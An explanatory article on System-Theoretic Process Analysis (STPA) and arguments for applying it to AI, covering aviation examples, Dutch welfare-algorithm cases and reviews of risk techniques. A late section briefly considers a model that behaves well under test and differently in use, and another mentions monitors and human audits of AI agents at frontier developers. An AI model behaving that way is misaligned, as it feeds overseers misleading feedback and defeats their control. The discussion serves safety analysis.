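# Applying STPA hazard analysis to AI safety: the arguments and the case studies

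## How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering in which analysts look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Analysts study how people, software and organisations control the system and look for ways that control could be inadequate, including when every part works as specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the theory behind STPA, and she and her MIT colleague John Thomas set out the procedure in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Engineers have applied it to aircraft, spacecraft, cars, medical equipment, nuclear plants and weapons. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) estimate that industry has used STPA for roughly ten to twenty years.

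Since about 2022, a small number of papers have argued that AI developers should use STPA too. Several teams have tried it on medical software, image generators, automated vehicles and the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Almost all of this work examines harm that could occur rather than harm that has occurred.

### From failed components to inadequate control

Safety engineers long handled complexity by taking a system apart. They examined each component, estimated how likely it was to fail, and combined the estimates into a figure for the whole. Several well-established techniques follow this pattern or a close relative of it:

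- Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts. Analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace what each failure would do to the system.
- Fault tree analysis runs the other way. Analysts start from one unwanted event and work down through the combinations of simpler faults that could produce it.
- In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a team takes the intended behaviour of a process, such as the flow through a pipe, and considers what would follow from each deviation: too much flow, too little, none.
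- Bow tie analysis puts one unwanted event at the centre of a diagram, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts then mark the controls that should stop the causes and the controls that should soften the consequences.

The bow tie is popular because it is simple, but it assumes a linear chain of causes and ignores interactions between them. Koessler and Schuett (2023) point out these limitations in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of risk techniques that AI developers might borrow.

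An accident can often be described fairly well as a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, and at some operating pressure the tank bursts and throws fragments at people and equipment. An engineer can estimate a rough probability for each event and can break the chain with a barrier or a thicker tank wall. This reasoning holds as long as the components act independently, behave in the assembled system as they do when tested alone, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. It also requires failures to occur at random with a stable frequency, because otherwise there are no probabilities to multiply.

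Software does not meet these conditions. A program does not wear out, and it follows its instructions every time, even in circumstances its writers never considered. People do not fail at a fixed random rate either. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argued that models built on chains of events work well for physical failures in relatively simple systems, but that the systems built since the Second World War were stretching those models to their limits. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old, and that the causal assumptions behind fault trees, HAZOP and bow ties are no longer complete.

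The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is the sort of accident she has in mind, because the legs, sensors, program and engines all worked as designed. The spacecraft used descent engines to slow its fall, and its software had to shut them down at the moment of landing. Sensitive sensors on the legs detected contact with the ground, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this signal, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software engineers had also decided to start the program early to even out the load on the processor, so it was running when the legs unfolded. It registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

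*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes a comparable case on an Airbus A320. Thrust reversers help an aircraft stop but are dangerous in the air, so software kept them locked until it detected a landing. Its criteria for a landing included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. On one landing, the aircraft touched down without meeting the criteria, so the software kept the reversers locked for nine seconds, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire.

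Leveson and Thomas trace such accidents to flaws in the engineering process, so they would mostly agree that the people who wrote the requirements failed in both cases. Their narrower point is that analysts who check each component against its specification will not find an error in the specification itself, and will not easily find one in a company's management. In a passage quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), Leveson complains that event-based models poorly represent structural deficiencies in an organisation, weak management and a flawed safety culture.

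Her alternative is the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory of why accidents happen. According to STAMP, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Whether a valve is safe, for example, depends on the plant around it. To keep a system safe, someone or something has to impose constraints on how the parts behave together, and accidents happen when those constraints are missing or inadequately enforced. Component failures are still one cause among several.

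Leveson and Thomas illustrate the idea with air traffic. If every airline chose its own routes and times, chaos might follow when they all tried to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon. The airspace would be dangerous even if each airline ran its own aircraft perfectly. Air traffic controllers keep the aircraft apart and the traffic moving, which the airlines cannot do separately. "Control" here includes a pilot moving a lever and a computer sending a signal to a valve, but also maintenance schedules, training, insurance, regulation and the incentives a company sets for its staff.

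Control depends on information, and much of STAMP's account of accidents relies on this. A controller (a person, team, organisation or program) issues control actions to the thing it controls and receives feedback about the result. It uses the feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of the state of that thing, and chooses its next actions based on that model. In a person this is a mental model, and in a program it is a set of stored values, although engineers commonly speak of what the software "believes". If the process model is wrong, the controller can make a decision that is reasonable given its information but has disastrous results.

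Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz contributed a small, harmless example to the handbook. The rudder pedals in her university's flight simulator kept breaking, though the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The cause was missing feedback. A real aircraft pitches slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots kept pressing the pedals longer and harder than they needed to. The obvious remedies, stronger pedals or sterner instructions to the pilots, would not have supplied the missing feedback.

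STAMP is a theory with no procedure of its own. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) distinguishes the two procedures built on it by their purpose. Investigators use Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) after an accident to find the inadequate control that led to it. Designers and assessors use STPA to find inadequate control before it leads to an accident, in a system that may not exist yet.

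### Losses, hazards and the system boundary

STPA has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with the wheel brakes of an airliner. In the part of their example used here, the automatic brake supplies too little braking during a landing and the crew does not make up the difference by hand.

Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Most lists start with death and injury, but a loss can be anything the stakeholders want to prevent, such as pollution, a leak of private information, a failed mission, or damage to a company's reputation. For the aircraft, the relevant losses are injury or death and damage to the aircraft or to objects outside it.

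A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst-case surroundings. To identify hazards, analysts first have to draw a boundary around the system, which should enclose what the designers can control. Hazards and losses need separate names because a loss can also depend on conditions outside that boundary. At a nuclear plant, for example, engineers can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Whether people die after a release depends partly on the wind and the location of the nearest town, which the engineers can't control. In the braking example, the boundary encloses the crew, brake computer, hydraulics and wheels, but not the rain on the runway.

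The hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Analysts can divide a hazard this broad into narrower ones. The one relevant to the brakes is that the aircraft does not decelerate enough on landing, after a rejected takeoff or while taxiing. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that the aircraft must decelerate at no less than a certain rate within a certain number of seconds of landing. Leveson and Thomas leave both figures blank because a real project would fill them in as the design matured.

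Beginners often misstate hazards. Some write "brake failure", which is a possible cause of a hazard and returns the analysis to component failures. Others write "aircraft in flight", a state that can lead to losses but that nobody wants to prevent. The word "unsafe" doesn't help either, because the list of hazards is meant to define what unsafe means for this system. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list short, usually to no more than seven to ten hazards.

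### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers sit above the things they control, so commands go down and feedback goes up. A layer in the middle both takes and gives commands. For example, an aircraft's automation takes commands from the pilots and gives commands to the machinery.

In the control structure for the wheel brakes, the flight crew is at the top. Below the crew is the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), a computer with two controllers. Autobrake applies the brakes automatically on landing if the crew has armed it, and a hydraulic controller operates the valves. Below the BSCU are the hydraulics and the wheels. The crew can bypass Autobrake by pressing the brake pedals.

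Analysts then assign each controller responsibilities, which determine the feedback it needs. The BSCU has to pulse the brakes when the wheels skid, so it needs wheel speeds to detect a skid. It has to start braking when the aircraft lands, so it needs a sign of landing, such as a signal from switches that register weight on the wheels. The crew has to monitor the braking and take over if the BSCU malfunctions, so it needs feedback that indicates a malfunction. Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the information to carry out a responsibility, or two controllers that can send contradictory commands to the same valve.

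The diagram is a map of functions. A line from air traffic control to the pilots means only that a channel for instructions exists or will exist. In later steps, the analyst considers whether the instructions arrive, whether they are right and whether the pilots follow them. The same notation can also show the managers, companies and regulators above them, whose control actions are budgets, procedures and rules. This is a large part of why people who study AI have been drawn to the method.

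### Unsafe control actions

The third step takes every control action in the diagram and considers how it could lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that, in some particular context and under worst-case conditions, will do so. There are four ways for an action to be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas apply all of them to the crew's use of the brake pedals:

| How the action is unsafe | The crew's manual braking |
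|---|---|
| A controller does not provide it | The crew does not brake by hand on landing although Autobrake is giving no braking or too little |
| A controller provides it | The crew brakes during a normal takeoff, or presses the pedals too lightly or too hard |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew brakes before touchdown, which can lock the wheels or burst a tyre, or too late to avoid another object |
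| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The crew releases the pedals before reaching a safe taxi speed, or holds them until the aircraft stands still on an active runway |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook an unsafe control action that belongs in one of them.

A well-formed UCA has five parts. In the first row of the table, the source is the crew, the type is "does not provide", the control action is manual braking, the context is a landing on which Autobrake provides too little braking or none, and the link is to the hazard of insufficient deceleration. Beginners most often leave out the context, but the entry is useless without it because almost no action is unsafe in every context. For example, the system is meant to brake on landing, but braking during takeoff can send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

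The context must describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes them to be. For example, the entry should be "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing", because the mistaken belief is a cause of the unsafe action, and analysts identify causes in the next step.

Analysts also should not remove an entry from the table just because a safeguard exists. For example, Leveson and Thomas still treat a weak Autobrake as a danger even though the crew can brake with the pedals. STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the safeguard fails too. For the same reason, analysts do not have to estimate how likely a UCA is. This spares them much guesswork about software and people, but the table therefore does not show which entries deserve money first. Analysts can rank the entries by the severity of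 the losses they lead to, but they need another source for likelihood.

Reversing an unsafe control action (UCA) gives a constraint on the controller. For example, the crew must brake manually on landing when Autobrake provides too little braking. This constraint is correct but adds little, because no crew sets out to break it. It is more useful to find out why a competent crew might.

### Loss scenarios and safety requirements

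The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which describe what would cause an unsafe control action or stop a correct action from working. The causal order is easy to get backwards because analysts write down the loss first, then the hazard, the unsafe control action and the scenario. The events themselves would happen in reverse. On the runway, the circumstances in the scenario lead a controller to act unsafely, the aircraft enters the hazardous state, and a loss follows if the surroundings are bad enough.

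A controller may act unsafely because it has broken down or lost power, its decision rules are flawed, another controller has sent it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. If the process model is wrong, Leveson and Thomas require analysts to explain why. The controller may have received false, late or no feedback, or it may have misread accurate feedback.

The wheel-speed scenario is an example of misreading. The crew has armed Autobrake and the aircraft touches down. As the anti-skid function pulses the brakes, the wheel-speed signal may drop to zero for a moment. The sensor can be accurate, because a locked wheel has zero speed even while the aircraft is moving. But the BSCU treats zero wheel speed as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, so Autobrake gives no brake command and the aircraft doesn't slow down enough.

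This scenario explains Autobrake's unsafe action but not the crew's. Koessler and Schuett, retelling the example, write that the wheel-speed signals mislead "both controllers", but in the handbook the scenario applies only to Autobrake. Pilots do not use a wheel sensor to judge whether they are moving, so the crew's omission needs its own scenario, which can follow the same pattern. Suppose the crew learns of trouble with the BSCU through a fault indication. In this case none appears, because the BSCU's sensors work, its program runs, and its stored values indicate that the aircraft is stopped. The crew has armed Autobrake and seen it work on every earlier landing, so they assume for some seconds that it is working now. The wheel-speed signal has thus misled the crew too, but only indirectly, through the BSCU.

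In other scenarios, Autobrake takes the same unsafe action because the BSCU has not detected touchdown and still treats the aircraft as airborne. Leveson and Thomas list possible causes: the wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and turn too slowly, filtering delays the speed signal, a crosswind landing produces conflicting indications from the two sides, or a sensor or switch fails. The A320 accident happened for much the same reason. The aircraft was on the ground, but its software had not registered the landing.

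In other scenarios, the controller acts correctly but its command is not carried out. The BSCU sends the brake command, but a wiring error stops it, a hydraulic leak leaves too little pressure, or an earlier command has switched the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU. Many of these are ordinary component failures, which STPA still includes. To cover security as well as safety, analysts also consider at each point whether an adversary could cause the same condition by forging a signal or blocking a command.

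Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing scenarios to a list of factors such as "sensor failure" and "delayed signal". Such a list amounts to an FMEA and omits how factors combine. The wheel-speed scenario requires an anti-skid function, a rule for detecting a stop and a crew that relies on automation, none of which is a defect on its own.

Analysts derive requirements from the scenarios, usually far more specific ones than the constraints of the third step. For the wheel-speed scenario, an engineer might require that the BSCU never infer a stop from wheel speed alone while anti-skid is active, and that it check the reading against the aircraft's inertial sensors. For the crew's scenario, the engineer might require a display of the deceleration Autobrake is actually achieving, so that the pilots no longer depend on a fault light. Thomas's 2020 tutorial lists further uses for scenarios, including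 operating procedures, operator training, test cases and audits. Analysts link each requirement to its scenario, each scenario to a UCA, and so on up to the losses, so that if someone later proposes changing the anti-skid software, the team can look up which hazards the change affects.

The steps do not have to run in order. If an unsafe action matches no listed hazard, a hazard is usually missing from the list, and the analysts go back and add it. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a rough diagram before any design exists, because a flaw costs least to remove at that stage. They also claim that STPA finds causes that older methods miss, which Koessler and Schuett describe as contested. The brake example shows at least that the method can lead to a different remedy. An engineer who looked only for failed parts might have responded to a weak Autobrake by fitting a more reliable wheel-speed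 sensor, which would not have helped because it would also have reported zero.

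## The theoretical argument: Dobbe on AI harm as a property of whole systems

Unlike the engineers in the brake example, people who build AI systems often cannot say what each part should do or read the program that goes wrong. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that Leveson's approach still suits these systems. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), a chapter written for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, applies seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI.

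Dobbe argues from three claims. The first is that safety is an emergent property, so nobody can find it by inspecting one part of a system. The second is that an AI system includes the model, the people who operate the system or live with its decisions, and the institutions that set the rules. The third is that AI is a form of software-based automation, which safety engineers have decades of experience with. He concludes that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that developers and governments need a hazard analysis that covers the context of use, the people affected and the surrounding institutions.

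Dobbe criticizes technical research on "AI safety", which he says concentrates on a model's objective, data and parameters and neglects how people use it. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023) similarly traces many machine learning (ML) risks to how development choices interact with the context of use, rather than directly to poor development or low performance.

The claim about safety comes from Leveson, and the claim about what an AI system contains is close to a definition. The comparison with older software is easier to dispute, because programmers wrote that software line by line, while a trained model's behaviour comes from its training. Lessons from older software may therefore not apply to trained models.

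### The seven lessons

| Leveson's idea | The problem with AI | The tool Dobbe recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Developers remove bias from a policing model, but the police use it in a biased way | Identify hazards for the whole system, including the places its data come from |
| 2. Chains of events cannot adequately describe accidents that involve a whole organisation | Tesla explains a fatal crash by what the car and driver failed to notice | Set constraints on people, machines and institutions, and decide who enforces each one |
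| 3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Training makes bad outputs rarer without ruling them out | Specify the goals, actions, observations and knowledge that safe control requires |
| 4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Reporters blame a distracted test driver for a death | Align the mental models of designers, operators and affected people |
| 5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Developers struggle to set safety requirements for large language models | Use STPA, and include the organisations that supply the software |
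| 6. Systems drift towards higher risk | The auditing of AI systems is in its infancy | Set up audits, incident investigations and reporting systems |
| 7. Blame is the enemy of safety | Gaps in accountability for AI invite finger-pointing | Build a "just culture", in which staff can report problems without fear |

The policing example illustrates most of the argument for looking beyond the model. Suppose a police force uses a model to predict criminal activity, and the developers adjust it until it passes a fairness test. Officers still decide whom to stop. If they already over-police certain neighbourhoods, they will record more arrests there, and developers may train the next model on those records. If they do, the bias will return even though the correction to the first model worked as intended. An analyst who draws the system boundary around the model alone will miss this loop, so Dobbe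 would also include the patrols and the data collection.

Two fatal crashes illustrate Dobbe's objection to searching for a single culprit. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing a highway in Florida, and its driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board also acknowledged human error, but it found that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods and that its vision system could not identify a crossing truck. Dobbe infers from these findings that two safety constraints were missing. The system must prevent drivers from disengaging for long periods, and its vision system must either detect crossing trucks or operate only where its errors cannot create a hazard.

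The other crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian while the test driver was looking at her phone. The board named the driver's behaviour as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and inadequate protection against complacency. Dobbe's remedy comes from Leveson's principles for sharing control between people and machines. Operators should have more than one way to restore a safe state, be able to act in small steps with time to see the effect, and be able to notice and reverse an error before it does harm.

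Dobbe draws his third lesson from a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and lost their homes, and some people took their own lives. Dobbe analyses the case with four conditions that any controller must meet: it must have a goal that includes the safety constraints, be able to act on the system, be able to observe the system's state, and have a model of how the system behaves. The risk classification system could act, since it informed decisions about families. But it relied on illegitimate inputs, its designers had not modelled what a false accusation does to a household, and it had no safeguards. He argues that if the designers had included the families' finances and health in the model, they could have written constraints to rule out unjustified accusations.

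The fifth lesson is about what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Materials limit what a mechanical engineer can build, but software has no such limit, so developers keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do. She traces nearly all serious accidents involving software to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Dobbe considers large language models the clearest case of this and calls them unsafe by design.

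The last two lessons are about organisations. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that defences tend to decay, especially under pressure to cut costs, and that the decay is predictable enough to manage. Dobbe wants audits and reporting systems to detect it. He adds that staff will not use a reporting system if they expect their reports to be used against them. He points out that even in aviation, which has a strong reputation for safety culture, competitive pressure led Boeing to bypass checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX, two of which crashed.

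### What the chapter can establish

Dobbe argues for using STPA but does not apply it himself. He recommends it in a few paragraphs under the fifth lesson, for software and for risks from relying on cloud platforms. He also sketches how several government bodies make decisions about households, but he does not list unsafe control actions or loss scenarios. Most of his examples are past harms, and official investigators had already explained the two car crashes. In that respect, his discussion is closer to CAST, the method for investigating accidents, than to STPA.

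This kind of argument can refute the general claim that a fair or accurate model makes a safe system, because one sound counterexample is enough and the policing loop is a good one. It can also direct an analyst's attention to things like where the training data come from. But Dobbe chose his cases because they fit the lessons, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI harm comes from interactions and how often from the model itself. We would also need empirical evidence to know whether an analyst using STPA would have found the danger in advance, when the missing safeguard was one of many possible omissions, and whether another method with an equally wide boundary would have missed it.

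Dobbe himself calls it naive to think that developers can apply these strategies in a straightforward way, because the flexibility of AI makes it hard to model the process they are trying to control. He suggests the main benefit might be to help people decide whether to use AI at all.

### Khlaaf's argument from software assurance

Heidy Khlaaf draws on the practice of certifying software to reach a related conclusion in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits. She objects to the way AI researchers borrow techniques such as FMEA from hardware safety, for much the same reasons as Leveson. These techniques assume that single parts fail at random, whereas a software fault stays until someone changes the design. They also miss failures that emerge only in the whole system.

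She argues that the usual approach to software, assessing the hazards and developing the program with a rigour that matches the risk, is not enough either. Analysts also need techniques such as STPA or safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) to examine the behaviour that emerges when complex subsystems interact.

This supports STPA, but only in one sentence, and it treats the method as one option among several. Khlaaf's own proposal instead borrows the operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a vehicle can work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. For AI, she would describe the application, the users, the route by which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of the people affected and the assets at stake, and then look for hazards in the combinations. One of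 her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data represent some groups poorly, so that it is more likely to miss cancer in a patient who is not white. She thinks nobody can assess a general-purpose model without such limits, because it has too many possible uses. She notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

Khlaaf and Dobbe agree that a safety claim needs a context, but they disagree about probability. Khlaaf's risk index combines a hazard's likelihood with its severity, the kind of calculation Dobbe warns against in the third lesson. She concedes that determining these likelihoods for AI is still an open problem. She also separates safety from alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue human goals and values. Alignment is a requirement about the system's purpose, and a system that meets a well-meant requirement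 can still do harm.

### Dobbe's work on public bodies

Dobbe and several colleagues have since looked for evidence in the Dutch government. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024), they interviewed twelve professionals from ten organisations. Half worked for bodies that use machine learning and half for agencies that supervise its use, and they ranged from data scientists to senior managers. None was an expert in system safety, so the interviewers asked broad questions about "the risks" and ways to reduce them. The researchers started with codes taken from Leveson's concepts, added others as they read the transcripts, and had a second person code the material. They ended with 328 coded quotations.

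The risk factors fell into five groups: organisational complexity, an underdeveloped safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and system complexity. Much of what the interviewees described lay outside any model. In one case, a citizen suffered a series of wrong decisions until all the parties met and discovered that the agency receiving the data interpreted the data differently from the agency that had issued it. Other interviewees complained that staff stop thinking about safety once they have a checklist, or that consultants take their knowledge with them when they leave. Several doubted that untrained civil servants could meaningfully check a model's output, although doing so was their job.

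The researchers also looked for themes they expected from system safety and found four missing or neglected. The interviewees did not mention explicit safety goals and constraints, or the tendency to drift towards higher risk. They valued clear responsibilities but paid little attention to a control structure from legislators down to operators. They knew about biased data but treated bias as something to fix inside the model, not in the practices that produced the data. Delfos and colleagues argue that policymakers should give all four themes more attention.

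The study is better evidence about the professionals' views than about the theory. The researchers started from the hypothesis that systems theory describes machine learning systems best, and they said that contrary observations would count against it. But they took their first codes from that theory, and where the interviews did not match it, they treated the mismatch as a gap in the interviewees' thinking. Hardly anything an interviewee said could therefore have counted against the hypothesis. Delfos and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning cannot show systems theory to be the best lens or the only one. The interviews do support the narrower claim that people who run and supervise these systems see much of the risk in the organisation around the model.

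The childcare benefit scandal offers firmer ground because the harm happened and investigators documented it. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), a short paper, applied STPA to the Dutch tax administration after the fact and found three mechanisms:

- **Uncoordinated control.** Several divisions entered and updated warnings about citizens in one database, each by its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered a warning or acted on it.
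- **A runaway feedback loop.** The administration kept a list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any signal about a person on the list and passed it to a caseworker, and until 2019 the administration also used data from the list to train and test those models. People stayed on it for 4.8 years on average.
- **Mismatched mental models.** A tick in a box labelled "1x1" meant that a case needed further assessment. Staff at the debt collection centre had been told otherwise and took it as proof of fraud, which cost the person the right to a personal payment plan.

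Only the feedback loop involves a trained model, and better accuracy on the list's own data would not have broken it. This is a documented case of the pattern Dobbe had described for policing. But Enbergs and colleagues already knew the outcome, and they matched it to mechanisms familiar from Leveson's work. They show that her concepts fit the scandal, which is a weaker result than showing that officials could have foreseen it.

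Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, came closer to a test. They used public documents to apply a form of STPA to a model that Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The model's selections led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city stopped using it in 2021. Journalists later found that it performed poorly and singled out people from vulnerable groups. The researchers identified five types of hazard that could have resulted from introducing the model and considered whether techniques for explaining its decisions would have helped with each. Several of the major hazards would have remained even if the city had used a model that people could interpret.

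### When the danger lies in what a model has learned

The Rotterdam analysis implies that inspecting a model is not enough to make its use safe. It doesn't establish whether inspection is necessary, and Dobbe's argument is weaker on this point.

In the brake example, engineers could trace the fault to a rule that treated zero wheel speed as a stop, and they could rewrite the rule. The fourth step of STPA depends on this kind of knowledge. The developers of a trained model write the training procedure, and the model's behaviour follows from it. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems. The people they consulted said they had control over data and design choices but little insight into what the models had learned. The researchers therefore drew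 their system boundaries around the processes of development and use instead of around the model.

This complicates the comparison with older software. Leveson usually traces software-related accidents to flawed requirements, and the remedy is to write better ones. But a developer can specify the right requirement and still train a model that does not follow it.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) is a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. Dobbe accepts that nobody can rule out unsafe outputs from large generative models, which he regards as inherently inscrutable. The people around the model must therefore either find a way to work with unsafe outputs so that they cause no harm, or establish that the outputs are too dangerous and reconsider using the model.

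Dobbe uses weather forecasting in aviation as an example of a model whose unreliability is tolerable. A wrong forecast may be costly, but crews can correct it with live measurements, and they have trained for sudden changes in the weather. The errors are tolerable because pilots have another source of weather information and time to respond. Under those conditions, analysts do not need to know why the model errs. They can list the unsafe things it might do, which is the third step of STPA, and make sure that something other than the model can detect and correct each one.

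Many uses of AI do not meet those conditions. A general-purpose model can do so many things in so many settings that no list of its unsafe actions will be complete. The person responsible for catching errors may also have no independent way to recognise them. Delfos and colleagues heard that the internal complexity of neural networks kept civil servants from checking whether the outputs made sense. In such cases the safeguard fails because people do not know enough about the model.

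The hardest case would be a model that has learned to behave well under test and differently in use. An analyst could record this as a loss scenario in which the overseers receive misleading feedback. STPA would then produce a requirement for better feedback, but no way to get it. Someone would have to study the model itself, which is the technical research that Dobbe considers overemphasised. His systems view can show where such research is needed and what would depend on it, but can't replace that research.

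The overseers of such a model fail two of Dobbe's four conditions, because they lack adequate observation and an adequate picture of what they control. Dobbe therefore calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models or other solutions. This advice follows from his premises and is useful to a hospital or a ministry, which can decline to buy the model, but it is less useful to a frontier developer that has already decided to train it.

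### The objection to control and feedback

A separate objection, which Rismani and colleagues list among the known limitations of STPA, is that an analyst who describes every interaction as control and feedback will capture collaborative decisions and social influence poorly. Two doctors may reach a diagnosis together without either directing the other, but the diagram tends to put one above the other. People can also influence decisions without giving commands. One of the data scientists in the Dutch interviews said that managers push for machine learning because it is "new and hip" and they like to boast about their spending on AI. That pressure affects which systems a government builds, but it is hard to say which arrow in a control structure would represent it.

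One reply is to use Leveson's broad sense of "control", as Dobbe does in his 2022 chapter, where even a culture in which staff report hazards counts as a form of control. This brings culture into the analysis but makes the analysis somewhat less precise. An analyst can say that a pilot brakes too late or releases the brakes too soon, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a culture to stop too soon.

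Rismani and colleagues address another part of the problem by letting roles change with the context. If a hospital requires physicians to follow an alert, the software in effect controls them, whatever its designers call it. Analysts can draw a different diagram for each arrangement, which accounts for control that changes direction but not for people who influence one another as equals.

In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (2025), Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe also carried out an actor analysis, which maps the interests, perceptions and resources of everyone involved, before applying STPA to algorithms in Dutch social security. The actor analysis identified influence that a chart of formal powers would miss. Interest groups, which had little formal power, and the country's new coordinating supervisor for algorithms, which had none at the time, both worked through informal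 channels.

They also had a more basic reason for the addition. STPA begins with losses that the stakeholders agree on, and in aviation nobody disputes that a crash is a loss. In social security, the agencies have to both serve citizens and catch fraud, and the balance between the two has shifted with Dutch politics. *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration* (Nouws and Dobbe, 2024) likewise supplements system safety with legal theory, to find places where officials could use AI to act arbitrarily. Both papers partly answer the objection by bringing in a second body of theory to supply what system safety lacks, which in a sense concedes the objection.

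The framing does have one advantage over a looser description of influence, in that it can expose control that exists only in name. Some of the Dutch interviewees described citizens as controllers of the government's algorithms. Delfos and colleagues checked this against the four conditions and found it unrealistic, because citizens cannot see the risks, do not understand the systems and have too few means to act.

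## The argument from reviewing risk techniques: Koessler and Schuett

Dobbe and Khlaaf work out what kind of analysis AI systems need from the nature of those systems. Koessler and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead reviewed techniques that other industries already use, looking for ones that AI developers could adopt. They wrote their 2023 review for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

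Koessler and Schuett focus on catastrophic risks, which they loosely define as risks of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. AI had never caused a catastrophe of that kind, so they could not pick techniques by their record of preventing one and set out criteria instead.

### From more than 100 techniques to ten

Koessler and Schuett began with IEC 31010, an international standard that lists popular techniques for assessing risk. They then looked at practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, using official guidelines, textbooks and conversations with risk managers. This gave them more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones. They had four grounds for excluding a technique:

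- It covers only risks to the business. Business impact analysis, for example, helps a company plan for disruption to its own critical processes.
- It neglects rare, extreme events. Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs, tends to play down outcomes that are unlikely but very harmful.
- It aims to make people reliable at routine tasks. Human reliability analysis does this by estimating how often people will make mistakes at each step of an activity.
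- It comes from the study of hardware reliability. On this ground they dropped FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees, which they also considered too simple for risks that involve complex interactions.

The last two exclusions were provisional. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett saw no routine task at these companies that could lead to catastrophe if an employee did it badly. They said they would reconsider if employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system. That condition is now closer to being met. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the safeguards of a typical frontier developer from public documents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They assume that staff review code written by AI agents and audit a sample of what automated monitors flag. Human reliability techniques address problems like a tired reviewer approving the hundredth change of the day.

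Among the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett preferred those that can examine complex interactions, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and clarify how the future might develop. They generally favoured qualitative techniques, because nobody has good data on the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe, but kept a few quantitative ones. Where several techniques were very similar, they chose one to represent the group.

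IEC 31010 does not list STPA. Koessler and Schuett added it because it can deal with complex interactions, and they cited Dobbe and Khlaaf on why AI risks involve so many of them. The review therefore does not independently support the theoretical argument, because it relies on that argument to justify including STPA.

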